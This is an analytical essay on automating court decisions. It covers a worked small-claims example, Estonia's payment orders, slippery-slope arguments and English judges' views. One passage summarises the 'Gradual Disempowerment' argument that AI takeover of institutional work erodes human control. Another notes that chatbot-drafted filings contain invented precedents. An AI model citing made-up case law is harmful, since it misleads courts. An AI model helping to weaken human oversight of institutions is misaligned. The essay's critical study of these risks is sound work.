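# Automated decisions in the courts: from small claims to full automation

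## How courts decide and what automating them would mean

Automated decision-making in the courts means using computer systems to do some or all of a judge's work in settling a dispute, from sorting new filings to writing the judgment. Courts have kept records and taken filings by computer for decades. Large language models are newer. These systems are trained on text and can answer questions and write documents, which matters here because judges spend much of their day reading and writing. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, tells American trial lawyers that such systems can already read both sides' papers and draft a tentative ruling, and he expects overloaded courts to find them hard to turn down.

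Small claims are an obvious place to begin automating court decisions. These are civil disputes below a money limit set by law, and they go through a simplified procedure. A common worry is that once machines decide small claims, they will come to decide larger cases and then appeals, until human judgement has no place left. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "decide" covers, because a court's decision involves several jobs.

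### One invoice, step by step

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes appellate judges' work as essentially deciding according to the law on a given set of facts. That fits an appeal court, where the facts are mostly settled already, but a court of first instance, which decides a case first, has to establish them.

In an invented case, a printer sues a café owner for 900 euros, the price of 2,000 menus. The owner says that the colours came out wrong and that she complained by telephone three days after delivery. The printer says he heard nothing for three weeks, until he sent a reminder.

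At intake, the court checks that the form is complete, the fee has arrived, the sum is under the limit and this is the right court, then sends the papers to the owner. Nearly all of this is following rules. The owner in this example answers. If she had ignored the papers, many legal systems would have let the court order payment without asking who is right and skip most of the remaining steps. A machine that issued such an order would have processed a form, which is much less than judging a dispute.

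So the court has to find facts. It has an invoice, a delivery note, two photographs, a record of a four-minute phone call on the third day, and two people who disagree about what the call concerned. The court has to decide which of them to believe, without a rule that settles the question.

Then the court has to find the law in the sales statute and in case law, the past decisions from which courts draw legal rules. Some of those decisions are precedents that the court must or may follow. Suppose the statute requires buyers to report defects "within a reasonable time", and earlier courts accepted ten days for printed goods but rejected two months.

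Applying the law means asking whether three weeks was reasonable. But if the judge believes the owner about the telephone call, that question no longer arises. A judge therefore moves back and forth between the steps instead of completing them in a fixed order.

Discretion covers the choices that the law leaves open, such as whether the price should fall by 200 euros or 400, whether the owner may rely on a photograph she sent a day late, and whether she can pay in instalments. The judge then writes reasons, so that the loser knows why she lost and a higher court can check the reasoning.

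The last step is a possible appeal, in which a party asks a higher body to correct the decision, either by deciding the case afresh or by looking only for errors. An appeal over a 900-euro invoice may well cost more than the invoice, which makes the first ruling final in practice even if the rules allow an appeal. An error in a small claim does less damage but is also less likely to be corrected, which weakens the case for treating small claims as the safe place to experiment.

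The menu case is slightly awkward, but many cases are not. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes much judicial work as manual and highly repetitive, with long files that differ in only a few features and almost identical judgments. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil. When the same dispute arrives a thousand times, most of the steps have the same answer each time, and the case for automating them is strong. The paper reports that some systems cut processing time by more than half, but that figure comes from IBM and is best treated as a seller's claim.

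### From research help to a decision that no person sees

A system can enter this sequence at many points and take over more or less of it.

| Degree | What the system produces in the menu case | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Research help | A list of earlier decisions on late complaints about printed goods | Reads the file, picks the decisions that matter, decides |
| Summary | Two pages on what each side claims and which documents support it | Decides, perhaps without opening the full file |
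| Draft ruling | A complete judgment with reasons | Adopts, changes or rejects it |
| Recommended outcome | "The owner pays 600 euros" | Accepts the figure or overrides it |
| Automated decision | An order that binds both sides | Nothing, unless someone complains |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A draft ruling already contains a recommended outcome, and it may be harder for a judge to reject than a figure alone, because the judge would then have to write another judgment. In *AI Jurisprudence*, Datzov (2024) uses three broader tiers (AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated Judges) and argues that a fine-grained scheme is needed to settle which tasks a machine could take over in which types of case.

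Courts can also combine degrees of automation. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes two basic hybrids. In one, the system acts as a kind of permanent law clerk to a human judge. In the other, machines decide low-level cases and a human hears the appeals. A court could use both, so that the person hearing an appeal against a machine's decision also has a machine's help.

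The most important distinction is between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions. In a machine-assisted decision, a person reaches the outcome and a system helps to research, summarise or draft. In a machine-made decision, the system determines the outcome, whether or not a person signs it. The signed judgment can look the same in both cases. One judge might read the whole case file, form a view and sign the draft because it matches that view, while another reads only the draft and signs because it seems plausible. Only the first judge would have noticed if the draft had been wrong.

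A judge can also lose control of the outcome before the drafting stage. Suppose the system's summary leaves out the telephone record. A conscientious judge who works from the summary will hold, with careful reasons of her own, that the owner complained too late. Although she formally decides the case, the omission determines the result.

Lack of time also discourages careful review. A judge who must approve sixty drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so she will not read a file that takes forty. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's answer without enough checking, makes careful review even less likely. A signature is therefore weak evidence of human review. Better evidence would be whether reviewers have the file and the time to read it, how often they change the result, and what happens to those who change it often. A change rate near zero is ambiguous, because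 it could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking its output.

### The slippery-slope argument

The argument against automating small claims first is roughly that it would lead to courts without judges, without anyone ever voting for them. A machine is easiest to accept in a 900-euro dispute, because a human judge may cost more than the sum at issue and a wrong result ruins nobody. But once the system is running, nothing about the existing limit on claim size explains why it should stop there. Lawmakers would raise the limit, larger cases would follow, appeals against machine rulings would pile up, and the appeal bodies would want machines as well. Each step would look modest compared with the one before it.

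People who argue this way need not think that the first step is bad. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Volokh, an American law professor, points out that those who stop now and those who choose later are different people. This answers the standard objection that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. Even if a line can be drawn between A and B, the argument depends on whether later voters, legislators and judges are likely to draw it there.

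A money limit looks weak on this test. Volokh observes that later judges may find a principle attractive but its boundary arbitrary, and so keep the principle and drop the boundary. If the limit were 1,000 euros, they might keep the principle that machines may decide when a judge would cost more than the dispute is worth, but drop the figure as arbitrary.

Volokh describes several ways A can lead to B, and three of them plausibly apply to courts. One is that A makes B cheaper. His example is street cameras. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it, but three in ten of each pro-camera group object to the price. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42 per cent and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56 per cent (14 plus 42) and passes. Once the cameras are paid for, the objection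 to the price is gone, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent. No one's preferences have changed, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least. In a court, the costly items would be the filing portal, the structured case data, the trained staff and the statute that lets an order issue without a judge. After a legislature has paid for these in small claims, extending them to 5,000-euro claims costs comparatively little.

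A law can also shift attitudes, because people who lack the time to study a question often treat the law's existence as evidence that the law is sound. Volokh conjectures, but says he has not proved, that this effect is stronger where few people hold firm views, where the public trusts the institution and where the subject looks technical. Civil procedure seems to meet at least the first and last conditions. Volokh adds that people may credit A with successes it did not cause, or count its benefits and miss its harms. For example, the court's next annual report will show a shorter queue, but no report will show that a café owner wrongly paid 900 euros and did not appeal.

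The third way works through inattention, without anyone having to change their mind. A rise in the limit from 1,000 to 1,500 euros is too small to be news, and Volokh remarks that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. Something similar happens inside courts. He writes that each judge on a panel may in theory review a colleague's draft from scratch, but in practice judges defer because they cannot debate every detail of every case. A judge with a stack of machine drafts has the same reason to defer.

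Volokh was writing about guns, speech and surveillance, and he supports the mechanisms with hypotheticals and historical examples rather than measurements. Applied to court software, they give reasons to look for a slide but don't show that one is happening.

The argument is fallacious chiefly when it treats a possible sequence as a certain one. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law-review article on such arguments, points out that one step makes the next more likely but does not logically entail it, or even make it highly likely. A long chain is therefore less likely than it seems. If each of four steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 24 per cent. An argument that names no mechanism linking the steps gives no reason to assume even a 70 per cent chance for each.

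Volokh concedes that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are well informed and those at either extreme prefer the middle position to the opposite extreme. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no automation, 40 per cent want it for small claims only and 30 per cent want it everywhere. The middle group can vote with those who want it everywhere to introduce it for small claims, then with those who want none to stop it spreading. A first step can even make the next one less likely. A small-claims system that failed in public, for example, would presumably reduce support for full automation.

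If machines reach small claims in one year and appeals five years later, the first step may have led to the second. But a backlog and better software may have caused both, in which case refusing the first step would not have prevented the second. Anyone who opposes the first step for fear of the second therefore has to name a mechanism, show that its conditions hold in the court at hand, and claim that the second step is likelier with the first than without it. They also have to count the benefits lost by refusing. Volokh calls it an inefficiency when people reject a useful first step only because they fear the second, and he suggests a firm legal barrier to the second step so that they can accept the first with less worry.

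### Two accounts of gradual displacement

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) describes how automation changes what people want from a court, whereas the small-claims argument is about machines moving from small cases to larger ones. The paper distinguishes "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement in the individual case, from "codified justice", which favors standard rules over discretion. Machines are good at codified justice and make it cheaper to provide. As courts use them, people come to value consistency and speed more and discretion less, which makes further use of machines more attractive. Re and Solow-Niederman call this feedback "Value Updating" and expect it to have the greatest impact in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where discretion has mattered most.

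The law itself can change to suit the machine. For murder, a legal system might replace a moral element such as a "malignant heart" with elements that a system can measure. In the menu case, a legislature might replace "within a reasonable time" with "within 14 days". A human judge could still sit in every case but have much less to judge, and a count of the cases that machines decide would not show this change.

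Codified justice is older than AI. A review of the article in the online law journal Jotwell notes that Re and Solow-Niederman cite the American federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use for disability benefits as examples. They also do not think the outcome is inevitable. They discuss experiments, attempts to program equity into the systems, a division of labour between people and machines, and, most promising in their view, a larger public role in the market for court software. The reviewer illustrates the division of labour with football, where video evidence generally settles whether a goal counts but is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off. The reviewer sees a risk that video tilts refereeing towards codified justice, and thinks it is too soon to say whether that is good for the game.

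In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim about economies, cultures and states. They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them, and that this dependence weakens as machines take over the work. In a few paragraphs on courts, they suggest that AI in lawmaking and judging could reduce human discretion and make the law so complex that people struggle to deal with it directly. Their argument is about incentives and includes no evidence from courts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a premise they share, openly or not. These scenarios face a further difficulty in courts, because a legislature or a higher court can order a system switched off.

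### Four questions for every case

These arguments predict things that an observer can check, court by court.

- Did the range of cases widen? A higher money limit, a new type of dispute or a move from first instance to appeals would count. A larger number of the same cases would not.
- Did the human's share shrink? The formal rule may stay the same while judges go from reading files to reading summaries, or while the law leaves them less to decide.
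- Who could refuse? It might be the parties, the judge, both or neither. A right to refuse also means little if using it costs more than the claim is worth.
- Was any step reversed? If so, it matters who reversed it, how long that took, and whether the people whom the system had wronged got anything back.

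## Estonia's automated payment orders and the robot judge that was never built

Estonia has not given a machine a judge's job, though writers on court automation often cite it as the first country to do so. It does run a procedure in which a computer generates binding orders to pay, and creditors file tens of thousands of claims through it each year.

### How the story spread

On 25 March 2019 the American magazine Wired reported that Estonia was planning a "robot judge". The World Economic Forum repeated the story the same month in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog*. It said the Ministry of Justice had officially asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system that would analyse the documents in a small claim and reach a decision, which a human judge could then revise. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services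 of 28-year-old AI whizz* put the limit for these claims at 7,000 euros and described the project as still at an early stage.

Four days after the Wired article, a blog post from Bournemouth University, *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019), suggested that the Estonian project might be the first attempt to give an algorithm authority to decide legal cases. All three pages relied on Wired, so they add no independent confirmation. *Your Honor, AI*, in the Harvard International Review, went further, saying that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software over the course of 2019. The article opens with a tenant who files a small claim against a landlord and can expect a judge to hear the case almost anywhere except Estonia.

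On 16 February 2022, almost three years after the Wired article appeared, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called it "misleading" in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one.

The evidence supports what the denial says about the software. *Estonia* (2026), a survey by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, describes the country's courts as cautious about AI in core judicial work and lists no system that decides disputes. The denial's claim about ambition is harder to accept. The survey quotes Villu Kõve, the chief justice, who said in 2020 that AI might one day handle some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. The ministry's denial also describes a plan to automate payment orders. Wired's story may have come from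 that plan, but this is a guess, and the figure of 7,000 euros matches neither the old limit for payment orders (6,400) nor the present one (8,000).

### What the payment-order system does

A payment order is a court order to pay a fixed sum. A creditor can get one without a trial if the debtor does not contest the claim. Other countries have similar procedures, including the online money claims service in England and Wales. In Estonia, one department in the town of Haapsalu handles applications for the whole country, according to the Estonian Courts' *Payment Orders Department* page. The ministry said in 2022 that the department handled about half of all civil cases.

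In *AI Systems’ Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023), Kai Härmand, a judge at Harju County Court, dates the semi-automated process to 2006, citing the act that created the procedure on 1 January of that year. But the regulation that set up the courts' e-filing system dates from 2008, so the automation may be somewhat newer than the procedure.

If the printer who wants 900 euros for his menus were in Estonia, he would apply through a public online portal. A company with thousands of debtors can send its applications straight from its own software. Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*, the official English text, requires him to state the sum, any interest, and brief descriptions of the circumstances and of the evidence he could use in a trial. He must also affirm that the debt is due, that he has met his own obligations under the contract, and that he knows a deliberate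 lie to the court may be a crime. He does not have to attach the invoice or any other document at this stage, as the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* guide confirms.

The court then has ten working days to accept or refuse the application. Most of the conditions are ones that a program could test against the form:

- The whole claim, with interest and extras, comes to no more than 8,000 euros.
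- The interest and extras do not exceed the main debt.
- The claim comes from a contract, with a few exceptions such as some motor insurance claims.
- In a consumer contract, the cost of credit and the late interest stay under legal ceilings.

If the application passes, the café owner receives a "proposal for payment" with a notice that the court has not fully verified the claim. She has 15 days to pay or object, or 30 if she lives abroad. She can object on the enclosed form or in any other format, and she doesn't have to give reasons.

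If she objects, the case moves to ordinary proceedings before a judge, unless the printer asked in advance for it to end there. If she admits 600 of the 900 euros, the court orders her to pay the 600 and the dispute over the other 300 continues. If she pays in full, the court closes the case. If she does nothing, the court issues a payment order, which the printer can enforce like a judgment. It covers the debt, his court fee and 20 euros for his costs.

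According to the ministry's statement, in 2022 court officials conducted the procedure, while the system tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents. Some checks, such as those on the debtor's address, were still manual, and nobody had to sign what the system generated. Härmand likewise describes human oversight of jurisdiction and the delivery of documents. According to IDEAL, a guide to cross-border debt enforcement, a judge, an assistant judge or the information system itself can issue the European version of the order. These accounts leave it unclear whether an official looks at every domestic order before it goes out, but the application contains no evidence for an official to weigh.

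### Why the system needs no case law

In a 2011 analysis for the Estonian Supreme Court, Margit Vutt explains that the payment order procedure does not establish facts. According to the memorandum accompanying the original bill, the court grants an application without checking whether the creditor has proved the claim.

The bill originally contained one legal test, which required a court to refuse any application that was not "persuasive", meaning that the claim would fail even if everything in it were true. Suppose a gym claims a full year's fees from a member who cancelled in March. To apply the test, someone would have had to know whether contract law lets a gym charge for the months after a cancellation, and might have had to read case law to find out. Parliament passed the act without the clause. A debtor can still appeal against an order on the ground that the claim is clearly unfounded,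 but the debtor has to raise the point.

A payment order issued this way is an automated decision, but the software did not replace a judge's reasoning, because the legislature had already removed that reasoning from the procedure. Having clerks apply the same rules by hand would not restore it. The Estonian system shows that a state can automate a procedure once the law has reduced it to form fields and deadlines.

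Külli Luha, an analyst at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, reports that payment-order cases took an average of 60 days in 2025, compared with 385 days for ordinary claims that a district court decided on the merits. Much of that gap probably exists because payment-order claims are undisputed, and would remain without any software.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The debtor's silence takes the place of the evidence used in a trial. But while some people stay silent because they know they owe the money, others misread the letter, fear the court or put off responding until the 15 days have passed.

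The law gives debtors some protection. The court cannot rely on a public notice to reach an individual debtor. A debtor can also appeal within 15 days of the order, for example if the proposal arrived late through no fault of hers or if a good reason beyond her control kept her from objecting. The listed grounds for appeal do not include misunderstanding the letter. Under the rules that IDEAL describes, an electronic document counts as delivered once the recipient opens it in the e-filing system or acknowledges it there without opening it.

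Debtors may not know that a computer is involved. The Oxford Institute notes that the courts tell people their case is in the expedited procedure, but that the official description does not mention semi-automatic decisions, although European rules on automated decisions give people some rights to information. Härmand, herself a judge, writes that a reader of the courts' website can work out that a computer is involved only by "an educated guess".

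Luha's figures for 2025 show how the cases ended. Maintenance claims, which are claims for family support, follow special rules within the same procedure.

| Outcome in 2025 | Debt claims | Maintenance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Court granted the application | 21,451 (63%) | 397 (43%) |
| Case moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 (22%) | 344 (37%) |
| Court closed the case | 4,236 (12%) | 179 (19%) |
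| Court dismissed the application | 750 (2%) | 12 (1%) |
| Total | 33,934 | 932 |

Nearly two in three debt claims ended in an order, in most cases presumably because the debtor did not respond in time. The number of objections is less clear, because closed cases include both debts that were paid and claims that the creditor had asked to close if the debtor objected. Even if every transferred or closed debt case had involved an objection, the share would be about 35 per cent. Maintenance cases went to ordinary proceedings considerably more often, perhaps because those debtors know the other side and have more to dispute.

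Nobody examined the 21,451 successful claims, so statistics of this kind cannot show how many were sound. Estonian judges came to believe that many of the consumer credit claims were unsound.

Lenders had been using the procedure to collect on loans. But consumer credit law requires lenders to lend responsibly and courts to check that they did, which a judge cannot do from an application without evidence. A court may therefore have to assess a claim even when the borrower does not dispute it. *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, from ERR News, reported that the courts and the payment-order department had agreed to stop processing these claims temporarily. Härmand, by then head of the civil division at her court, told the broadcaster that loans were going to people who should not have received them and that "we're just creating more debtors".

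Lenders and debt collectors objected. The head of Bigbank, a lender, said that her bank always checks borrowers' backgrounds but conceded that some firms pay out at once without any analysis. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, the collection industry warned of years of delay and a tenfold increase in workload. One chief executive argued that manual processing makes a case "extremely expensive for the debtor". This is a fair point about debtors who owe the money, since they tend to bear the costs. The argument is weaker where the lender should never have made the loan, because a cheap order then only helps the lender collect money that a court might have refused to award.

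According to Luha's statistics, the courts completed 58 per cent fewer consumer-credit cases through the payment-order procedure in 2025 than in 2023. A suspension would produce such a drop, although Luha does not name it as the cause. Many of the disputes have probably moved to human judges. Consumer credit was the largest category in ordinary claim proceedings in 2025, with 4,145 cases. ERR News reports no remedy for borrowers already under a payment order.

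### Whether the automation has spread

NJORD law firm's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure for orders* reports that the maximum claim rose from 6,400 to 8,000 euros on 1 January 2022. The 25% increase brought in larger claims of the same kind. Volokh expected reporters to ignore small steps like this, though this one may have been little more than an adjustment for inflation.

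Other changes narrowed the procedure. Since 2018 the code has excluded consumer contracts with very high interest, and the judges' suspension then removed a much larger group. Going by Luha's numbers, payment orders fell from about 57 per cent of new civil cases in 2024 to about 45 per cent in 2025. A debtor can still stop an order by objecting, even without giving a reason, and this rule separates the system from a robot judge. The tenant and landlord described in the Harvard International Review would also get a judge in Estonia if one of them disputed the claim.

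The courts have not automated decisions in disputed cases either. Härmand describes two AI tools in the courts, neither of which makes decisions. Salme transcribes hearings with a reported accuracy of about 92 per cent, and clerks correct the text. Krat removes personal data from judgments before publication. Early on, it misidentified enough names and addresses that staff had to recheck its work. The Oxford Institute adds that an assistant that summarises single documents is being tested in the digital case file.

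The ministry's plans go beyond its current tools. In its 2022 denial, it wrote that it wanted to automate procedural steps in every type of case, "including procedural decisions where possible", and to replace documents with structured data that would have legal force of its own. It expected that the payment order could become fully autonomous, and it left open using AI later to assist judges and court officials.

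The courts' development plan for 2024–2030, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice summarises, has two phases. The first covers translation, transcription, help with drafting, and calculating fees and claims. In the second, AI would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and prepare draft decisions, especially in standardised cases, while judges keep final responsibility.

The second phase matters more to the slippery-slope argument than the money limit does. If the 8,000-euro limit doubled, the system would still handle only uncontested claims, whereas a draft ruling in a contested case would give a judge a machine's proposed answer when there is evidence to weigh. Estonia is some way from that. Viljar Peep, who manages the ministry's judicial reform project, said in July 2025 that work on tailor-made AI tools was still "at the very early stages" and that nobody really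 knew how lawyers were using the freely available ones.

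## England and Wales: the proposal to let machines decide small disputes

Estonia's payment orders work because most debtors do not dispute the claim. Senior judges in England and Wales have begun to discuss the more ambitious idea of letting a machine decide small disputes in which both sides argue a case. So far the idea exists mainly in their speeches. The judges disagree about whether courts should do this, but several see growing pressure on courts to do so.

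### A flood of claims

*AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026) describes this pressure in the most detail. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, completed a review of the civil courts in 2016. He found that people with small or moderate claims had very poor access to justice, because a lawyer cost too much for the sum at stake and they might also have to pay the other side's lawyers if they lost.

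A chatbot removes much of that obstacle. Someone with a grievance can type it out as it comes to mind and get back a document good enough to start a case. The chatbot will also give basic legal advice, and Briggs told his audience in May 2026 that he had tried this himself. The only costs are the court's fee and perhaps a small subscription.

A chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, but a judge needs far longer just to read it. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, so extra claims might have paid for extra judges. The pandemic wiped out that surplus. More judges would now need tax money, and Briggs expects the criminal courts, which have their own long backlog, to get it first. He also doesn't think courts can or should raise fees to keep people out, citing a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees. He concludes that courts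 will have to use AI themselves or be overwhelmed by a "tsunami" of claims.

The argument so far supports only machine assistance. Briggs goes further because he doubts that summaries, research help and proofreading would raise judges' output nearly enough. If he is right, courts will feel pressure to let machines make some of the decisions too. But he doesn't estimate how many extra claims will come or how much time the tools save, and the argument depends on both. If claims rose by half, judges could keep up by cutting the average time per case by a third, which might be possible with good tools, but if claims tripled, they would have to cut it by two thirds.

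The extra work for judges also depends on how many of the new claims are defended, because an unanswered claim takes little or no judicial time. But defendants have chatbots too, and a café owner who would once have ignored a claim can now use one to write a reply in an evening.

Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president, also spoke of a "huge increase" in claims and said that courts may need to "fight fire with fire", according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was head of civil justice as Master of the Rolls, is more positive about the increase. He argued in a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), that more claims mean better access to justice, even if courts then need AI to process them.

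Judges disagree about whether AI-drafted court papers are easier to deal with. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a House of Lords committee that many judges find them shorter and easier to digest than what people without lawyers write unaided, as Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports. Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, complained in the speech LBC covered that such material is often inaccurate and makes cases slower to resolve. Both may be right, since a judge can read a tidy document faster but still need time to discover that a precedent in it is invented.

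A large increase in work may not lead to machine judges, either. A report on the legal industry in AI as Normal Technology predicts that judges will respond by taking longer over disputes or delegating more to their assistants, which would lower the quality of decisions. These outcomes are also bad, but neither requires new technology in the courtroom, and courts have long experience of both.

### How much of the backlog comes from AI

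Employment tribunals are a reasonable place to look for the flood of claims, because filing is free and many workers bring their cases without a lawyer. Tribunal figures show about 64,000 open single cases (those with one claimant) in March 2026, up about 42 per cent from 45,000 a year earlier.

That is a large rise, but the number of open cases grows whenever more cases arrive than the tribunals finish. The increase of 19,000 could come from more claims, fewer completed cases, or both. More redundancies, new employment rights or a shortage of judges could all contribute. To isolate the effect of AI, someone would need to know how many new claims came in, how many of the claimants used a chatbot to help write them, and how many of those claimants would not have filed without it. The last number is the hardest to get, but it is needed because a worker who would have filed anyway does not add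 to the total by using a chatbot.

Chatbots can also make each case bigger. Vos mentioned a report in The Times of a "kitchen sink" approach to employment claims, in which claimants include every complaint they can think of. He said he recognised the habit from his own years in practice, which had ended 17 years earlier.

The county courts, which hear most small claims, were already slow and still partly on paper when AI chatbots arrived. Briggs had complained of "the tyranny of paper" in 2016. Prince, in *How digital reform could rescue the county courts*, cites official statistics from 2025 showing that claimants waited most of a year for a hearing. Carr accepted before the Lords committee, in a discussion of cuts to legal aid, that people without lawyers tend to slow cases down. It is uncertain how much AI has added to these delays.

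More money might shorten the delays. Storey reports in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* that the government and the judiciary agreed a budget of £2.785 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27, up from £2.538 billion. The increase of nearly 10 per cent let the government lift the limit on sitting days in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime. The choice fits Briggs's prediction that crime would come first. It also shows that a government can pay for more human judging when it finds the delays embarrassing enough. Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told Storey's outlet that AI might ease some administrative pressure but could not replace investment in buildings and staff. Judges who call the turn to AI inevitable are assuming that the government will not make that investment in the civil courts.

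### Vos on consent that becomes automatic

Vos has repeatedly discussed machine decisions in speeches, and he has become more definite about where they are heading. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) told a legal technology conference in October 2025 that nobody could really explain to him why a machine should not assess personal injury damages. He then gave three reasons for hesitating. A court is the last resort, so a wrong decision usually stands. A machine may never reproduce human empathy and insight. And if people lose the ability to check what machines decide, human thinking may stop shaping the law.

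In April 2026, Vos told Scottish judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) that machines would at first decide routine cases only where the parties agreed, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much quicker and cheaper the machine was. In Sydney that August, he thought it quite likely that people would accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance".

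Those are Vos's forecasts, and he is much stricter about what ought to happen. He opposes machine-made decisions without the free and fully informed consent of the parties, and he says that Parliament would have to legislate before courts could decide cases without a human judge. He also believes that people will still need human judges for final appeals about their basic rights, though he leaves open whether every case should allow a final appeal to a human judge. Vos therefore expects the first of Volokh's steps but wants a firm legal barrier before the second.

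Whether consent can be that barrier depends on what people get if they refuse the machine. Suppose the printer from the menu case can have a free decision in ten minutes or wait a year for a judge. He will probably choose the machine, but his choice is weak evidence of which he would trust more if both were quick. Once most people choose the machine, the government has less reason to shorten the wait for those who don't.

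Both parties have to consent, and Vos does not discuss how this could limit the use of machine decisions. The printer wants his 900 euros soon, while the café owner may be happy for the case to take a year. If she can refuse, machine decisions may stay rare in the cases where they would save the most time. Lawmakers would then be tempted to treat her silence as agreement, as Estonia does with payment orders, or to charge her for insisting on a judge. Either change would make the consent requirement much weaker, even if the money limit stayed the same.

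Vos cites eBay as evidence that people already accept machine decisions. By his account, it handles 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention. Local Government Lawyer reports that he has used the example elsewhere to argue that many users prefer a fast result in low-value disputes. That may well be true, but eBay applies its own rules to purchases on its own site, and a disappointed buyer can still take the seller to court. A small claimant who loses before a machine judge would have no comparable recourse unless the law kept an appeal to a person. Vos makes a similar point when he calls a judicial decision a citizen's last chance to assert their rights.

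His consent rule also covers only decisions made by machines. A judge needs nobody's permission to use a machine for assistance, and Vos says he finds the line between assistance and decision-making the most difficult problem in the area. A program that a judge opens for legal research can also produce a recommendation on who should win, much faster than she can check it. He told the Sydney audience that if a judge faces 1,000 decisions, time and money "will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations".

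Vos also thinks it possible, even likely, that some judges will use AI in ways the official guidance does not allow. So a heavy caseload alone could lead a court from machine-assisted to machine-made decisions, without the law changing or the parties knowing.

### Briggs on what the public would accept

Briggs thinks the public, rather than judges, should decide how much human judging it is willing to fund, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. He calls this a "democratic question". He guesses that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a person to decide a case that threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or solvency. He suspects there is a threshold between the two that is hard to define and "may well shift over time".

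This threshold depends on how seriously a case could affect someone, which a money limit captures only roughly. A £3,000 judgment that is a nuisance to one defendant can lead to eviction for another. Neither Briggs nor Vos proposes a figure, and a legislature that wanted to follow Briggs would need more than a money limit. It might, for example, let a party ask for a human judge on grounds of hardship, although someone would then have to decide those requests.

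The guess is based on conversations during his 2016 review, and he says nothing since has changed his mind. Vos believes that younger people are less hostile to machine decisions than older lawyers are, but he cites no survey. Lord Pentland quoted a figure that 89 per cent of 500 legal professionals use AI, but this does not measure what their clients would accept from a court.

Experiments offer some evidence of whether people would see such a court as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They generally rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some conditions people rated the AI proceedings as no less fair than the human ones.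 The preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not listen to or understand the parties.

The first result supports Briggs, since people initially preferred a human. The last result fits less well with his suggestion that people value human judges partly for equity and mercy, which would be hard for a machine to supply. If people mainly doubt the machine's accuracy, their doubts could fade as machines improve, or as people come to believe they have improved. Vos expects this to happen, and it would move Briggs's threshold towards larger cases without anyone arguing that it should move.

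One reason for caution is that the participants were judging imagined proceedings and had no money of their own at stake. The experiments also predate the chatbots that many litigants now consult, and familiarity with these could have raised or lowered people's trust in machines. Above all, a government cannot infer from fairness ratings which court people would choose if the fairer one took a year longer. A small-claims court could find out by offering real litigants a choice between a judge and a machine, keeping the wait for a judge short enough to make that a realistic option, and asking the losers afterwards whether they accepted the result.

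Briggs also says the public must know how far AI is assisting or replacing the judge, a condition that would matter in any such trial. He asks whether a litigant really gets a human judge if the machine works out the answer and writes the reasons while the judge approves the plan and reviews the draft. If the public believed judges were still doing this work, it could not sensibly be said to have agreed to let AI do it.

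### Sales, Birss and the judge as checker

The public might accept machine decisions more readily if a competent person checked them. Lord Sales, the Supreme Court's deputy president, worries that judges may lose the skills to do this. He spoke at the law firm DAC Beachcroft in November 2026, and Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports what appears to be the same speech. According to Actualno, he said courts might come to accept some automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. But he also warned that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical abilities, and that the human reviewer may gradually become a rubber stamp.

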